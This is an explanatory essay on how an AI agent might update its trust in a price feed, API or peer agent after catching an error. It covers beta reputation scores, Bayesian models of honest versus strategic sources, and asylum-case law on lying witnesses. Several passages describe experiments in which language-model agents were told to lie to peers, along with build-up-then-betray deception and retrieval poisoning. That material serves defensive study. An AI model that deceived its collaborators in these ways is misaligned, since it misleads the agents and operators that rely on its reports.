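# How AI agents should revise trust in a source after catching it in an error

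## What one wrong answer can mean

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. In most current agents, a large language model makes these choices. The model's own knowledge has gaps and goes out of date, so the agent gets much of the information it needs by searching the web, querying databases and handing parts of the job to other agents. Anything it gets information from is a source. When an agent catches a source in an error, it has to decide how much to keep using that source. Online marketplaces have long faced a similar problem with their sellers.

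### What the agent can see

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents three tools with very different outputs. A web search returned up to five results, each with a title, an address and some text. A second language model read a document and returned a five-sentence summary, without any of the document itself. A code executor returned the number the program printed.

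An agent can check whose site a web page is on and compare the text with other sites. It usually cannot tell who wrote the text, whether someone changed it recently, or whether several pages that agree all copied the same source. Unlike a web page, another agent can answer follow-up questions, but its answers come from the same system that made the original error.

An API (application programming interface) is a service that other programs query and that answers in a fixed format. It may show the least of all. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four nearly identical queries to a commercial people-search service. Asked for staff with the seniority "vp" at companies in a certain size range, it returned 28,417 records. With "vice_president" in place of "vp" it returned none. With a hyphen instead of a comma in the size range it returned 160,884, exactly as many as with no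 size range at all, because the server had thrown the filter away. All four replies carried the standard code for success. (All four authors list an affiliation with Monid, the company whose gateway carried the queries.)

A "source" often has several components, too. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, follows a chain from the agent through a wrapper (the code that translates its requests) to an API and then to the tool. A harmless limitation in the tool can become a serious error when the agent mistakes a partial result for a complete one.

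### Forty right answers and a doubtful one

Suppose an agent buys parts for a small manufacturer using a price feed, an API that returns the current price of any part the agent names. The agent has checked 40 of the feed's answers, and all were correct. The 41st answer it checks lists an electric motor at $84, but the supplier's own page lists it at $97. The agent's checker raises a flag, a judgement that the answer was false.

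An answer flagged as wrong has at least seven possible explanations: an honest mistake, outdated data, a fault in the tool, a compromised source, deliberate deception, a misread question, or a correct answer flagged by mistake.

A wrong answer may be an honest mistake. Even a good source makes one now and then, and it is only weak evidence about the next answer, so the agent should note the error and carry on.

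Stale data is different because the error recurs. If $84 was last week's price, the feed will be wrong again whenever a price has just moved and right the rest of the time. The agent can ask for dated prices, or recheck only the parts whose prices move. Without a date, it may be unable to tell that a price is stale. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of plausible but wrong tool results, lists stale values among its error types but leaves them out of its tests, because recognising one takes earlier or dated evidence that the agent does not have.

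A fault in a tool can spoil every answer until someone repairs it. Moonwell, a lending protocol (a program that makes loans against cryptocurrency), once priced a token at just over a dollar when the market price was around $2,200. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* attributes the error to a badly configured price feed. An agent using such a feed should stop and recheck everything it took from the feed since the fault began. Once the feed is repaired, its record from before the fault counts again.

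A wrong answer can mean that an attacker has corrupted the data of a source whose operator is honest. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) describes how someone set up a thinly traded market in a token, whose rigged price then apparently entered the data behind another lending protocol's feed. The protocol valued the token at roughly 8,306 times its real price and lent about $3.5 million against collateral worth, by one reconstruction, $421. The feed's accuracy before the attack doesn't show that it is safe to use now, so the agent needs to know that the vulnerability has been fixed.

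A source that deceives deliberately chooses when to tell the truth based on what it gains, so its record of correct answers may be part of the deception. For example, a feed that earns commission from one supplier might quote 40 small parts correctly, then slightly misstate the price of the 41st because that order is large. In this kind of attack, called build-up-then-betray, correct quotes on 40 cheap parts are weak evidence that the quote on an expensive one is correct.

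In the last two explanations, the fault is on the agent's side. Its query for the motor may have matched a cheaper model in the feed, as with "vice_president" above. It should then correct the query and trust the feed as much as before. Or the flag may be a false alarm, for example because the supplier's page shows the retail price and the feed shows the trade price. In that case, the checker needs to be fixed.

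*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same division. It traces a bad tool output to the input, the context or the tool itself, and matches the repair to the cause, such as rewriting the request or switching to another tool. Misjudging the cause can do harm either way. An agent that mistakes deception for a slip goes unprotected on the next large order, while one that mistakes its own garbled query for deception drops a good feed and then sends the same query to the replacement.

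### Weighing the explanations

All seven explanations predict an answer that looks false, so seeing one does little to distinguish between them. An observation that is much more likely under some explanations than others is more useful, and an agent can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should change the probability of each.

Suppose, leaving the other five aside, that the agent thinks an isolated slip four times as likely as a lasting fault in the feed. That starting judgement is its prior: odds of 1 to 4 on a fault, or a probability of 20%. It now checks a 42nd answer, and this one is false too. If the feed merely slips 2% of the time, the chance of that was 0.02. If a fault is spoiling half its answers, the chance was 0.5. The likelihood ratio says how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under the other, here 0.5 / 0.02 = 25. The rule multiplies:

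posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 25 = 6.25

The posterior odds of a fault, meaning the odds after seeing the wrong answer, are 6.25 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. A correct 42nd answer would have changed the probability much less, lowering it from 20% to about 11%, because its likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.98, or about 0.51.

Other observations would help distinguish between other pairs of explanations. If $84 matches last week's price, stale data becomes more likely. If a reworded query returns $97, the agent probably misread its own question. If the supplier's invoice comes to $84, the feed was right.

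### Trust is one thing, reliance another

Reliability, trust and reliance are easy to confuse. Reliability is the true probability that a source's answer is correct, which the agent never sees. The agent's trust score is its current estimate of that probability. Even forty correct answers in a row leave that estimate imprecise, because a source that is right 98% of the time has about a 45% chance of producing such a run, and one that is right 95% of the time still has a 13% chance. Reliance is what the agent does with an answer, whether it acts on it, checks it first or ignores it.

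Jøsang (2009), who works on reputation systems, distinguishes "evaluation trust", a subjective probability, from "decision trust", a willingness to depend on someone even though it may end badly. The two can differ because reliance also depends on the stakes. Suppose the trust score is 0.98, and a check costs $1 and always catches an error. If a wrong price would lose $20 on an order, the expected loss from not checking is 0.02 × $20 = $0.40, so the agent should buy without checking. If it would lose $2,000, the expected loss at the same trust score is $40, so the agent should pay for the check.

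Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, point out that checking an unreliable partner is worth almost nothing if the result cannot change the decision. If the factory needs the motor today and only one supplier has it, the agent will buy it whether the price is $84 or $97, so paying to check the price wastes money, however little the agent trusts the feed. In one of their scenarios, a test costs 0.30 and lowers the expected later loss by only 0.046. Six of the seven language models they tried bought the test.

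### Two ways to fail

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes people's misuse of automation, which is relying on it when they should not, from disuse, which is rejecting what it can do. An agent can misuse a source in the same way, and this is worse when the agent is being exploited, meaning that the source, or someone behind it, profits from the agent's readiness to believe. The opposite failure is over-suspicion, which is distrust that does more harm through checks, delay and lost information than the errors it prevents would have done. It can be just as damaging. In a survival game that Chen (2026) ran with language models in *Trust Between AI Agents*, the model that never learned to trust a reliable teammate lost every scenario in which a teammate failed.

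*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison between the harm of ignoring a good source and the harm of believing a bad one. Models answered questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, and their answers were scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct answer. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 44.8 with the right pages, 22.3 with no pages and 4.7 when every search returned the wrong ones. Ignoring a good source therefore lowered its score by 22.5 points, and believing a bad one lowered it by 17.6. On those figures, it should keep using a source unless the estimated chance that the source is bad exceeds about 56%. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same conditions, which puts its threshold near 21%. These thresholds are crude, since real sources are seldom wrong every time, but it seems right that an agent can be more suspicious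 of a source when it can answer well without it.

An agent that is slower to drop honest sources also tends to be slower to drop deceptive ones. Suppose an honest feed is flagged on 2% of its answers, counting both slips and false alarms, and that the flags are independent. An agent that drops a source at the first flag will drop this feed within 100 answers about 87% of the time. If the agent waits for a third flag, it will do so only about 32% of the time. But a deceiver can then tell three lies before the agent drops it, instead of one, and it will save them for the largest orders.

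Price feeds in finance have failed both by accepting a bad price and by overriding a correct one. Nostra, the protocol in Rekt's account, blended the rigged quote with a clean one when it could have rejected them because of the gap between them. Aave, a larger lending protocol, guarded against such manipulation by capping the exchange rate of a token called wstETH at an earlier rate plus an allowance for growth. In March 2026 an update gave the cap a new reference date but could raise the reference rate only part of the way, because another safety rule limited how fast it could rise. According to the *Post-Mortem* by Chaos Labs, the company that ran the updates, the cap ended up about 2.85% below the true rate and overrode it. Aave then force-sold $26 million of collateral from 34 accounts whose owners had done nothing wrong.

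By Chaos Labs' account, the guard had by then run for about two years without a false alarm. The *Post-Mortem* by LlamaRisk, another of Aave's service providers, traces the bad update to a newly deployed component that this two-year record did not cover. Users asked for a breaker that would pause forced sales after an abnormal drop. Chaos Labs replied that this could defeat the purpose of the guard, which must sometimes hold the price below the live rate to reject a manipulated rate.

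An agent that excludes every source it suspects can also end up with no answer. In July 2026, the exchanges behind one cryptocurrency index disagreed so much that all of them exceeded the limit for potentially erroneous data. The index's rules excluded them all, and CF Benchmarks' *CALCULATION FAILURE of TrueFi* (2026) announced that there was no price.

Better evidence eases the trade-off. If a feed dates its prices, for example, the agent can forgive stale answers while still penalizing lies. But such evidence takes resources to get and is often missing, so the purchasing agent still needs a rule for handling the 42nd answer. Researchers have proposed five kinds of rule. Designers of reputation systems count errors, adding the flag to a tally with the forty correct answers. Bayesian models of testimony infer whether the feed is honest, careless or deceitful from how likely each kind of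 feed would be to make this error on this order. Economists try to deter deception by making lies unprofitable. In online learning, which studies decisions made in sequence as results arrive, the usual answer is to cap each source's influence so that none can do great harm, however good its record. Researchers who study retrieval poisoning, in which attackers plant documents for an agent's search to find, have the agent check claims against other evidence, whoever made them.

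## The case for counting errors

The simplest rule for the purchasing agent is to judge the price feed by its whole record. One wrong price after 40 correct ones is then one piece of evidence among 41, so the agent should lower its trust only slightly. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) gave this idea a mathematical form for online marketplaces such as eBay, where strangers trade and going to court often costs more than the goods are worth. Several systems from 2026 apply the same formula to language-model agents.

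### From a record to a score

Write p for the feed's reliability. Assume that p never changes and that each answer is right or wrong independently of the others. The probability of a particular run of s correct and f wrong answers is then p^s × (1 − p)^f. An agent that knows nothing about the feed can start by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the probability of the record. After rescaling so that the total probability is 1, the result is a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value of p now is:

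plausibility of p = (s + f + 1)! / (s! × f!) × p^s × (1 − p)^f

The more answers the agent has checked, the narrower the curve. Its mean is the trust score:

trust score = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 come from the prior, which in effect starts every source off with one correct answer and one wrong one. Without them, a source would get a perfect score after a single correct answer.

After 40 correct answers, the feed scores 41/42, or 0.976. The wrong price for the motor lowers this to 41/43, or 0.953. A feed with no record starts at 1/2, and an error on its first answer lowers its score to 1/3, a drop about seven times as large. In general, an error lowers the score by the current score divided by n + 3, where n is the number of answers the agent had checked before it.

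The curve also shows that after the 40 correct answers, the agent can be 95% sure the feed's reliability is above 0.93. After the error, it can be 95% sure only that the reliability is above 0.89. The feed would need another 41 correct answers in a row to bring the agent's mean estimate back to 0.976.

### Giving old answers less weight

The formula assumes that reliability never changes, but a feed can get a new owner or a bad software update. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies both counts by this factor before adding each new answer. With a factor of 0.9, the latest answer counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. Forty correct answers then add up to 9.85 instead of 40, and the score is 10.85/11.85, or 0.916. After the error, the 9.85 shrinks to 8.87, the count of wrong answers goes from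 0 to 1, and the score falls to 9.87/11.87, or 0.831.

That drop is nearly four times as large as the one without forgetting. The error is now competing with the equivalent of about nine correct answers, not 40, and because it is the newest answer it counts in full. A lower factor makes the drop larger still:

| Forgetting factor | Score after 40 correct answers | Score after one error | Limit on the score |
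|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.976 | 0.953 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.990 |
| 0.9 | 0.916 | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

Forgetting is most useful when a source becomes permanently unreliable. Suppose every answer from the feed after the first 40 is wrong. Without forgetting, its score takes 41 wrong answers to fall below 0.5, but with a factor of 0.9 it takes seven. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, simulated this kind of change in a test of Cairn, a service through which agents share ratings of websites, tools and other agents. Some agents answered correctly at first and then always wrongly. Cairn's ratings lose half their weight every three days, and its scores revealed 95% of these agents before the simulation ended.

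The disadvantage, shown in the last column of the table, is that a forgetting factor that is too low makes an agent too suspicious of every source. With a factor of 0.9, a source's score can never rise above 0.917, however long its record. At that score, the expected loss from not checking a $20 risk is 0.083 × $20, or about $1.67. That is more than the $1 a check costs, so the agent would check every such order forever, even if the feed were perfect.

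There is little guidance on how to choose the factor. Jøsang and Ismail suggest only that it should reflect how fast the source is likely to change. *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media* (Parmentier, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) notes that the system does not specify how much more new evidence should count than old. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) describes the need to tune such factors by hand as a common limitation. Recent designs vary widely. Cairn gives evidence a half-life of three days, while *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which scores agents that write to a common memory, uses 30 days.

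### Why a count may be enough

If errors are independent and the error rate is fixed, the agent can't do better than counting. The order of the errors and the gaps between them add no information about reliability beyond the two totals. Given the uniform prior, no estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the one from counting. Cairn's simulation included agents that answered correctly with a fixed probability, which is close to this ideal case, and their final scores differed from their true accuracy by only 0.017 on average.

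An error count needs enough answers to be reliable. *MDForge* (2026) describes a system in which language-model experts vote on how to set up molecular simulations, and it keeps a beta score for each expert. In the long run, the score approaches the expert's true reliability, but a single task allows only five successful trials, which is too few. In practice, the scores only stop a clearly poor expert from having as much influence as a good one.

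Counting errors also keeps the agent's response proportionate. An agent that drops sources at the first flag will soon lose an honest feed that is flagged on 2% of its answers. An agent that counts errors would typically give the same feed a trust score of about 0.97 after 100 answers and keep using it for small orders.

Counting errors is also easy to audit. An operator who wants to know why the agent stopped using a feed can look at two numbers and redo the division. Ordinary code can do the updating, so the language model only has to report what happened, as in a negotiation experiment in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026).

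### Counting colleagues' errors

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses beta scores in RAPS, a system in which language-model agents solve a problem together by exchanging messages. Each agent has a watchdog, a language model that checks whether a peer's message is useful or contains an error. The agent also collects other peers' assessments of the sender.

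RAPS rates a peer's work separately from its honesty as a witness, because a peer that does good work may still give false reports about others. To test a witness, the agent compares the witness's rating of a third agent with its own rating of that agent. If the two differ by too much, given the uncertainty in both, the agent lowers the witness's honesty rating. If the agent accepts the report, it adds the witness's counts to its own but gives them less weight.

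Unlike the feed's scores, a higher RAPS score means less trust. The score estimates the chance that a peer will misbehave, and an agent stops sending work to any peer whose score reaches 0.7. The forgetting factor is 0.9. With these settings and no witness reports, an agent cuts off a new peer at its second bad message, but cuts off a peer that has already sent 40 good messages only at its 12th bad message in a row.

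Li and colleagues tested the system on 153 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, and told some of the agents to lie. With one liar among five agents, reputation raised accuracy from 83.7% to 87.6%. With three liars, it raised accuracy from 33.3% to 83.0%. With no liars, accuracy was 88.2% with reputation and 86.9% without it, a difference of two questions.

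The result with three liars is striking, but the conditions favoured counting errors. The liars had instructions to tell only lies, so a bad record strongly predicted another lie. Turning reputation off also removed the watchdogs' judgements, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of keeping a record from the benefit of checking messages at all. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a liar can still do damage at the start, before the agents have any record to go on.

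*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of an agent's track record from the effect of checking its current answer. Ten agents, three of them malicious, answered the same questions, and the researchers used eight methods to combine identical sets of answers. On competition mathematics with the malicious agents present, beta reputation got 54.37% correct, the best of the seven simpler methods. MiniRep, which also assesses each current answer before deciding how much weight to give it, got 61.95%. Checking may not explain the whole gap, since MiniRep also limits the influence of agents that run on the same model. Without malicious agents, beta reputation did no better than a plain majority vote.

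A cut-off like the one in RAPS can also leave an agent with too few observations to count. In Cairn's simulation, agents that chose peers at random identified persistent liars almost perfectly. When they used only peers with good scores, the liars received too few requests to build up a bad record. Performance fell from 1.00 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the agents found every liar and accused no honest peer. An agent that relies on counting therefore has to keep sampling sources it doubts.

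### Counting by type of error

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to decide what an agent should do after a tool fails. Its Bayesian tool memory has a separate beta score for each combination of tool and error type. The score estimates how often the agent still completes its task after that tool produces that error. For example, a lookup tool might have a high score for timeouts and a low one for refusing permission.

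The agent's instructions include these odds, a list of substitute tools, and general rules, such as retrying at least once before trying anything else. The agent should retry if the odds of recovery are good, and switch to a substitute if they are poor and switching has worked more often.

The main test simulated customer service for a shop. Each tool call had a 40% chance of going wrong, up to five random failures per task. On 402 tasks held back from training, a small model, Qwen3-4B, succeeded 20.1% of the time without the memory and 36.9% with it. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, improved less, from 33.3% to 39.3%. The memory also made the agent slower and more expensive. In one run, Qwen3-4B used about 110,000 tokens per task with it and 70,000 without.

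Only part of the gain came from counting. Across all 1,339 tasks, including those from training, the counts from earlier runs raised the small model's success rate by 1.7 percentage points on their own. With uninformative starting odds in place of the counts, the substitutes and rules raised it by 10.5 points. Counting helped more when the agent kept updating the odds from one task to the next, which added another 7.1 points. But each update used the benchmark's check of whether the task had succeeded, which an agent in real use often won't have.

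The memory helped most when the error was obvious. After server errors, for example, the success rate rose from 6.2% to 31.2%. When a tool silently returned a plausible but wrong value, the rate fell from 33.8% to 29.2%. The purchasing agent's situation is much closer to the second case, since $84 looks like any other price. Chen and colleagues don't establish what caused the drop, but one plausible explanation is that an agent can't use the odds of recovering from an error it hasn't noticed, while the longer instructions may still distract it.

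### What the error was and what was at stake

The obvious objection to the basic formula is that it records only whether an answer was wrong. A price that is off by a cent on a box of screws adds 1 to f, and so does a price that is off by $13 on every motor in a large order. A deliberate lie also adds 1, so a source can offset a lie about something important with true answers about minor things. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from honest sales.

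Their answer is to give more weight to feedback on valuable transactions. Suppose the agent gives each answer a weight of 1 for every $100 at stake. Forty correct prices on $5 parts then have a total weight of 2, so the feed scores 3/4, or 0.75, instead of 0.976. A wrong price on a $500 order adds 5 to the weight of wrong answers, and the score falls to 3/9, or 0.33.

The agent can also keep a separate record for each topic. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, an agent with an excellent record in coding still starts at 0.5 the first time it answers a medical question. For high-stakes decisions, the same design replaces the raw success rate with the lower bound of a 95% confidence interval. For the price feed, that lower bound would be 0.912 after 40 correct answers and 0.874 after the error.

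Keeping separate records leaves less evidence in each one. If the feed's 40 correct answers covered eight kinds of part, five for each, every kind would score 6/7, or 0.857. The agent would then pay for a check whenever it stood to lose $20, although it would have skipped the check if it had used the combined score of 0.976. Someone also has to choose the topics, and the errors may depend on something else. For instance, any kind of part can have a stale price if its price has just changed.

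If the feed makes errors at random, an error on a $500 order is no stronger evidence of unreliability than an error on a $5 order. The agent already considers the stakes when it decides whether to check, so weighting errors by stakes in the trust score counts the stakes twice. The extra weight makes sense only if the source may treat large orders differently, perhaps because it gains more by lying about them, and the formula does not represent that possibility.

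Neither change helps much when errors come in clusters. After two wrong answers in a row, the chance that the feed's next answer is wrong is 6.8% by the plain count, and only 24% with a forgetting factor of 0.9. The earlier calculation, which was based on a specific cause, gave an 86% probability of a lasting fault after the second error. Since that fault makes half the feed's answers wrong, the chance that the next one is wrong is about 43%.

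## The case for asking what kind of source would make this error

Counting errors gives a lie and a slip the same weight. An agent could instead ask what kind of source would have made the error it caught. If an honest price feed would almost never misquote a motor's price in this way and a dishonest one often would, one wrong price can outweigh forty correct ones. Courts have argued for centuries over a crude version of this idea, the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in ...").

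### One lie from a witness

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, English courts presumed that a witness who had lied about one matter was unreliable about every other. By the early nineteenth century, judges were telling juries that they could draw this conclusion but did not have to. American courts that kept the rule often limited it further, to false statements that the witness knew were false and that mattered to the case.

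John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, attacked both forms of the maxim. He thought the mandatory form was wrong about people and the permissive form was pointless, since jurors can disbelieve a witness without it. In *Kadia v. Gonzales*, Posner (2007) quoted Wigmore's phrase "primitive psychology" and called the maxim discredited. Posner, a federal appeals judge, was reviewing the case of Henry Kadia, who said the authorities in Cameroon had repeatedly jailed and tortured him for his politics. Kadia testified that one arrest was on January 8, 2000, but his written statement gave the date as January 28. The immigration judge held this against him. Posner replied that anyone recalling events from more than four years earlier was likely to make such a mistake.

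The immigration judge also suspected Kadia of forging a supporting affidavit, because both it and Kadia's own statement misspelled "diehard" as "die heart". Posner found that this spelling is a common variant in Cameroon, so two honest writers could easily both use it. If it were rare, the match would be strong evidence of forgery, because two people writing independently would seldom both use it.

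Posner still accepted that some slips, even on minor matters, "show that the witness is a liar". Bea (2013), in *Li v. Holder*, defended the maxim by making almost the same distinction, holding that it applies only when a witness has knowingly lied about something material. Enying Li had sought asylum on the grounds that she had undergone a forced abortion in China and that the police had jailed her for attending a house church. She said that she was never baptised because the church first required six to twelve months of attendance, but by her own account she had attended for nineteen months. She also contradicted herself about her passport. The immigration judge disbelieved her about the church and rejected both claims. Bea upheld the decision because both claims depended on her word. Otherwise, he argued, applicants would make as many claims as possible and hope that one was not contradicted.

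Judge Morgan Christen dissented. She wrote that Li's baptism and passport had nothing to do with the abortion, and that some inconsistency was to be expected because immigration cases took an average of 580 days. Posner and Bea agree that a lie reveals more than a mistake. It is harder to tell when a contradiction is good evidence of a lie, and Li's contradictions could have come from confusion.

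Bress (2025), in *Ani v. Bondi*, had much stronger evidence of deceit. Daniel Ani had signed a statement admitting that he paid a woman to marry him so that he could stay in the United States, though he later said an official had coerced him. When he sought asylum from Nigeria, the immigration judge found most of his testimony about persecution believable and consistent. She rejected it anyway, noting that his account of the marriage had also been consistent until outside documents contradicted it. Bress upheld her decision. He added that a past lie does not automatically settle the matter, because judges must weigh all the circumstances. The Ninth Circuit (2026), the appeals court on which Bress and Bea sat, cited his opinion in June when it turned down another asylum seeker.

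The price feed's forty correct answers have the same weakness as Ani's consistent story: a liar could have produced them too.

### A reliable source or a random one

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this kind of reasoning in 2003. The model allows only two kinds of source, as Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn explain in *Formal models of source reliability* (2020). A reliable source always reports the truth, while a randomizer says "yes" with a fixed probability a, regardless of the truth. Bovens and Hartmann set a at 0.5 by default. The agent estimates the probability r that the source is reliable, rather than an error rate.

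Let h be the agent's probability, before it hears from the source, that some claim is true. The chance that the source is reliable and says "yes" is h × r. The chance that it is a randomizer and says "yes" is a × (1 − r). Bayes' rule then gives the new probability that the source is reliable:

new r = h × r / (h × r + a × (1 − r))

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a motor costs more than $90, and 90% sure that the feed is reliable. It asks the feed whether the price is above $90. If the feed answers "yes", r rises to 0.81/0.86, or 94%. If the feed answers "no", the agent uses 1 − h in place of h, and r falls to 0.09/0.14, or 64%. The agent's probability that the motor costs more than $90 also drops, to 32%. The agent revises both beliefs even though it has no supplier's page to check against.

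Now suppose the feed answers "yes" and later, asked the same question again, answers "no". A reliable source can't give both answers, so the probability of this pair of reports is 0 if the feed is reliable. If the feed is a randomizer, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Therefore:

new r = r × 0 / (r × 0 + (1 − r) × 0.25) = 0

The agent's trust in the feed falls to zero whatever its starting value, unless the agent was completely certain that the feed was reliable. Its belief about the price returns to where it began, because a source that answers at random provides no information about the price.

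This works only if the agent considers both reports together. Suppose it starts with r at 90% and h at 50%, and updates after each answer. The first "yes" leaves r at 90% and raises h to 95%. If the agent then treats these two numbers as independent starting values, the "no" lowers r only to 47%, because the agent has lost the information that if the feed was reliable, the first answer made a price above $90 certain. Merdes and colleagues note that the only way to avoid this is to remember every past report and recalculate from the original starting values. They consider that unrealistic, but a software agent can keep a log and recalculate with little computation.

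The drop to zero is justified only if reliable sources never make mistakes. The mandatory form of the maxim seems to need a similar assumption about honest witnesses. If reliable feeds give a wrong answer 2% of the time, the same contradiction lowers r from 90% to 41%, or from 99% to 89%. If the price moved between the two queries, both answers may have been correct.

A randomizer is also a poor model of a deceiver, who will usually tell consistent lies. The basic Bovens–Hartmann model does not include a source that lies systematically, although a rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson does. For the purchasing agent, the more worrying alternative to an honest feed is a strategic one, whose operator chooses when to lie based on what they stand to gain.

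### Forty correct prices and one suspicious one

Assume that an honest feed gives a wrong price 2% of the time, and that a strategic feed gives correct prices until an order is large enough to make a false price worthwhile. The agent starts with 99 to 1 odds that this feed is honest.

The feed first quotes 40 cheap parts correctly. An honest feed would do this with probability 0.98^40, or about 0.446, while a strategic feed would always do it. Multiplying the prior odds of 99 to 1 by 0.446 gives odds of about 44 to 1 that the feed is honest, a probability of about 98%.

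Then comes the $84 quote for the $97 motor. Suppose that the motor's supplier pays the feed a commission on each sale, that the order is large, and that the low quote would win it. An honest feed might misquote in this way by accident, but only about one in ten of its errors would happen to help it like this, so the probability is 0.002. Give a strategic feed a 0.5 probability of choosing this order to strike. Then:

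odds of honesty = 44 × 0.002 / 0.5 = 0.18

The probability that the feed is honest has fallen from 98% to 15%. The beta score falls only from 0.976 to 0.953.

If the feed instead lists the motor at $110, the error helps nobody, because it would drive buyers away from the supplier that pays the feed. An honest feed makes errors that don't benefit it 1.8% of the time. A strategic feed can make them too, through carelessness or on purpose to look innocent, so a single one doesn't prove the feed honest. If a strategic feed makes such errors half as often as an honest one, the odds of honesty double to 88 to 1, or about 99%. The agent may decide that the feed is a little less careful than it had thought, but it has slightly less reason to suspect the feed of lying.

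The forty correct answers lowered the odds of honesty from 99:1 to 44:1, because the strategic feed is assumed to quote every cheap part correctly, while the honest feed is assumed to err 2% of the time. The drop is partly an artefact of fixing that 2% rate, since an honest feed could be more accurate. But even an honest feed that never made a mistake would be no more likely than the strategic one to quote the cheap parts correctly, so the odds would stay at 99:1. However many cheap parts the feed quotes correctly, the agent can't rule out that it is strategic.

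### What the error was, whom it helped and when it came

Correct answers are much better evidence of honesty when the source had something to gain by lying. If a strategic feed lies on half of large orders, a correct quote on one of them is 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96 times as likely from an honest feed. Five such quotes multiply the odds of honesty by about 29. If the feed had given them before the suspicious price for the motor, its probability of honesty after that price would be 84%, not 15%. The agent would still have learned little about orders bigger than those five, since a strategic feed might quote correctly until a bigger order arrives and then lie.

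A motive alone proves little. Di Bello, in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Cross-examination Using Bayesian Networks*, argues that showing a witness had a strong incentive to testify against the defendant can cast doubt on everything the witness said, but also warns that expert witnesses are often paid and that an incentive need not be a reason for disbelief. Many honest feeds presumably earn commissions too. The commission matters in the calculation because it makes a strategic feed far more likely to report a false price of $84 than a false price of $110.

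The same lie can also mean different things depending on the motive. In *Sebugulu v. Gonzales*, the Second Circuit held that an immigration judge was wrong to count an asylum seeker's use of false papers in Uganda against him. A genuine refugee may well need false papers to escape. But in another decision, available on FindLaw, the same court let officials count a false identity against a man named Kone, who had used it to apply for permission to work when he was already safe in the United States.

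The same court had listed other falsehoods that need not taint the rest of a person's evidence in *Siewe v. Gonzales*, a 2007 case. Fleszar (2017), in *Finding Firm Ground*, summarises its five limits on the maxim:

- A judge must still assess evidence that has independent support.
- Forged documents that someone made to escape persecution may even support the claim.
- A falsehood on a side issue may not be enough to discredit the rest.
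- Neither may a false statement in an airport interview, which can feel threatening to someone fleeing their own government.
- A person who submits a false document without knowing it, or having reason to know it, has not shown dishonesty.

The first and last of these carry over easily to the price feed. If the feed is dishonest, the agent can still rely on any price it has confirmed against a supplier's invoice. If the feed only relayed a manufacturer's wrong figure, the error is weak evidence about the feed's own honesty, though the agent may want to know why the feed didn't catch it.

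An agent can also become suspicious before it knows that an answer is false, simply because the answer is so unusual. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, give the example of an email from a work acquaintance asking for money. Such a request is so improbable that the reader may suspect a scam. They model a reader who gives probability τ to the source's stated account of how it produces messages, and 1 − τ to some rival account. The reader then calculates how likely the message is in each possible state of the world:

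probability of message = τ × probability on stated account + (1 − τ) × probability on rival account

Suppose the feed announces that a supplier has halved its prices. The feed's stated account gives this message a probability of 0.02 if there is a sale and 0.002 if there is not. An agent that fully trusted that account would treat the message as ten-to-one evidence of a sale. But suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has hacked the feed, and that a hacked feed would announce a sale half the time, whether or not there was one. The two probabilities become 0.044 and 0.0269, and the ratio falls to about 1.6 to one.

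If sales were common, with stated probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, the same 5% doubt would leave the evidence at nearly seven to one. An agent that trusted the source completely would react identically to the rare message and the common one, because the stated probabilities give a ratio of ten to one in both cases. Noor and Yang prove that an agent that drops the property of reacting identically to equal ratios, but keeps the other rules of Bayesian updating, behaves as if weighing the source's account against a rival account.

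### When the numbers are guesses

The purchasing agent has a count of the prices it has checked, but it has no figures for what share of feeds are strategic, how often those feeds deliberately misstate a price, or how often an honest feed errs in its own favour. A sceptic could fairly object that the 15% is calculated from guesses about motives. The table shows the result when the starting odds are ten times higher or lower.

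| Starting odds of honesty | After 40 correct answers | Then an error that helps the feed | Or an error that helps nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 to 1 | 99.8% | 64% | 99.9% |
| 99 to 1 | 98% | 15% | 99% |
| 9.9 to 1 | 82% | 2% | 90% |

So a tenfold change in the prior can move the answer from 15% to 64% or to 2%. A tenfold error in either of the other guesses has the same effect. For example, if the chance of an honest feed making this self-serving error were 0.02 instead of 0.002, the result would again be 64%. An agent that reported "15% honest" as a measurement would mislead its operator.

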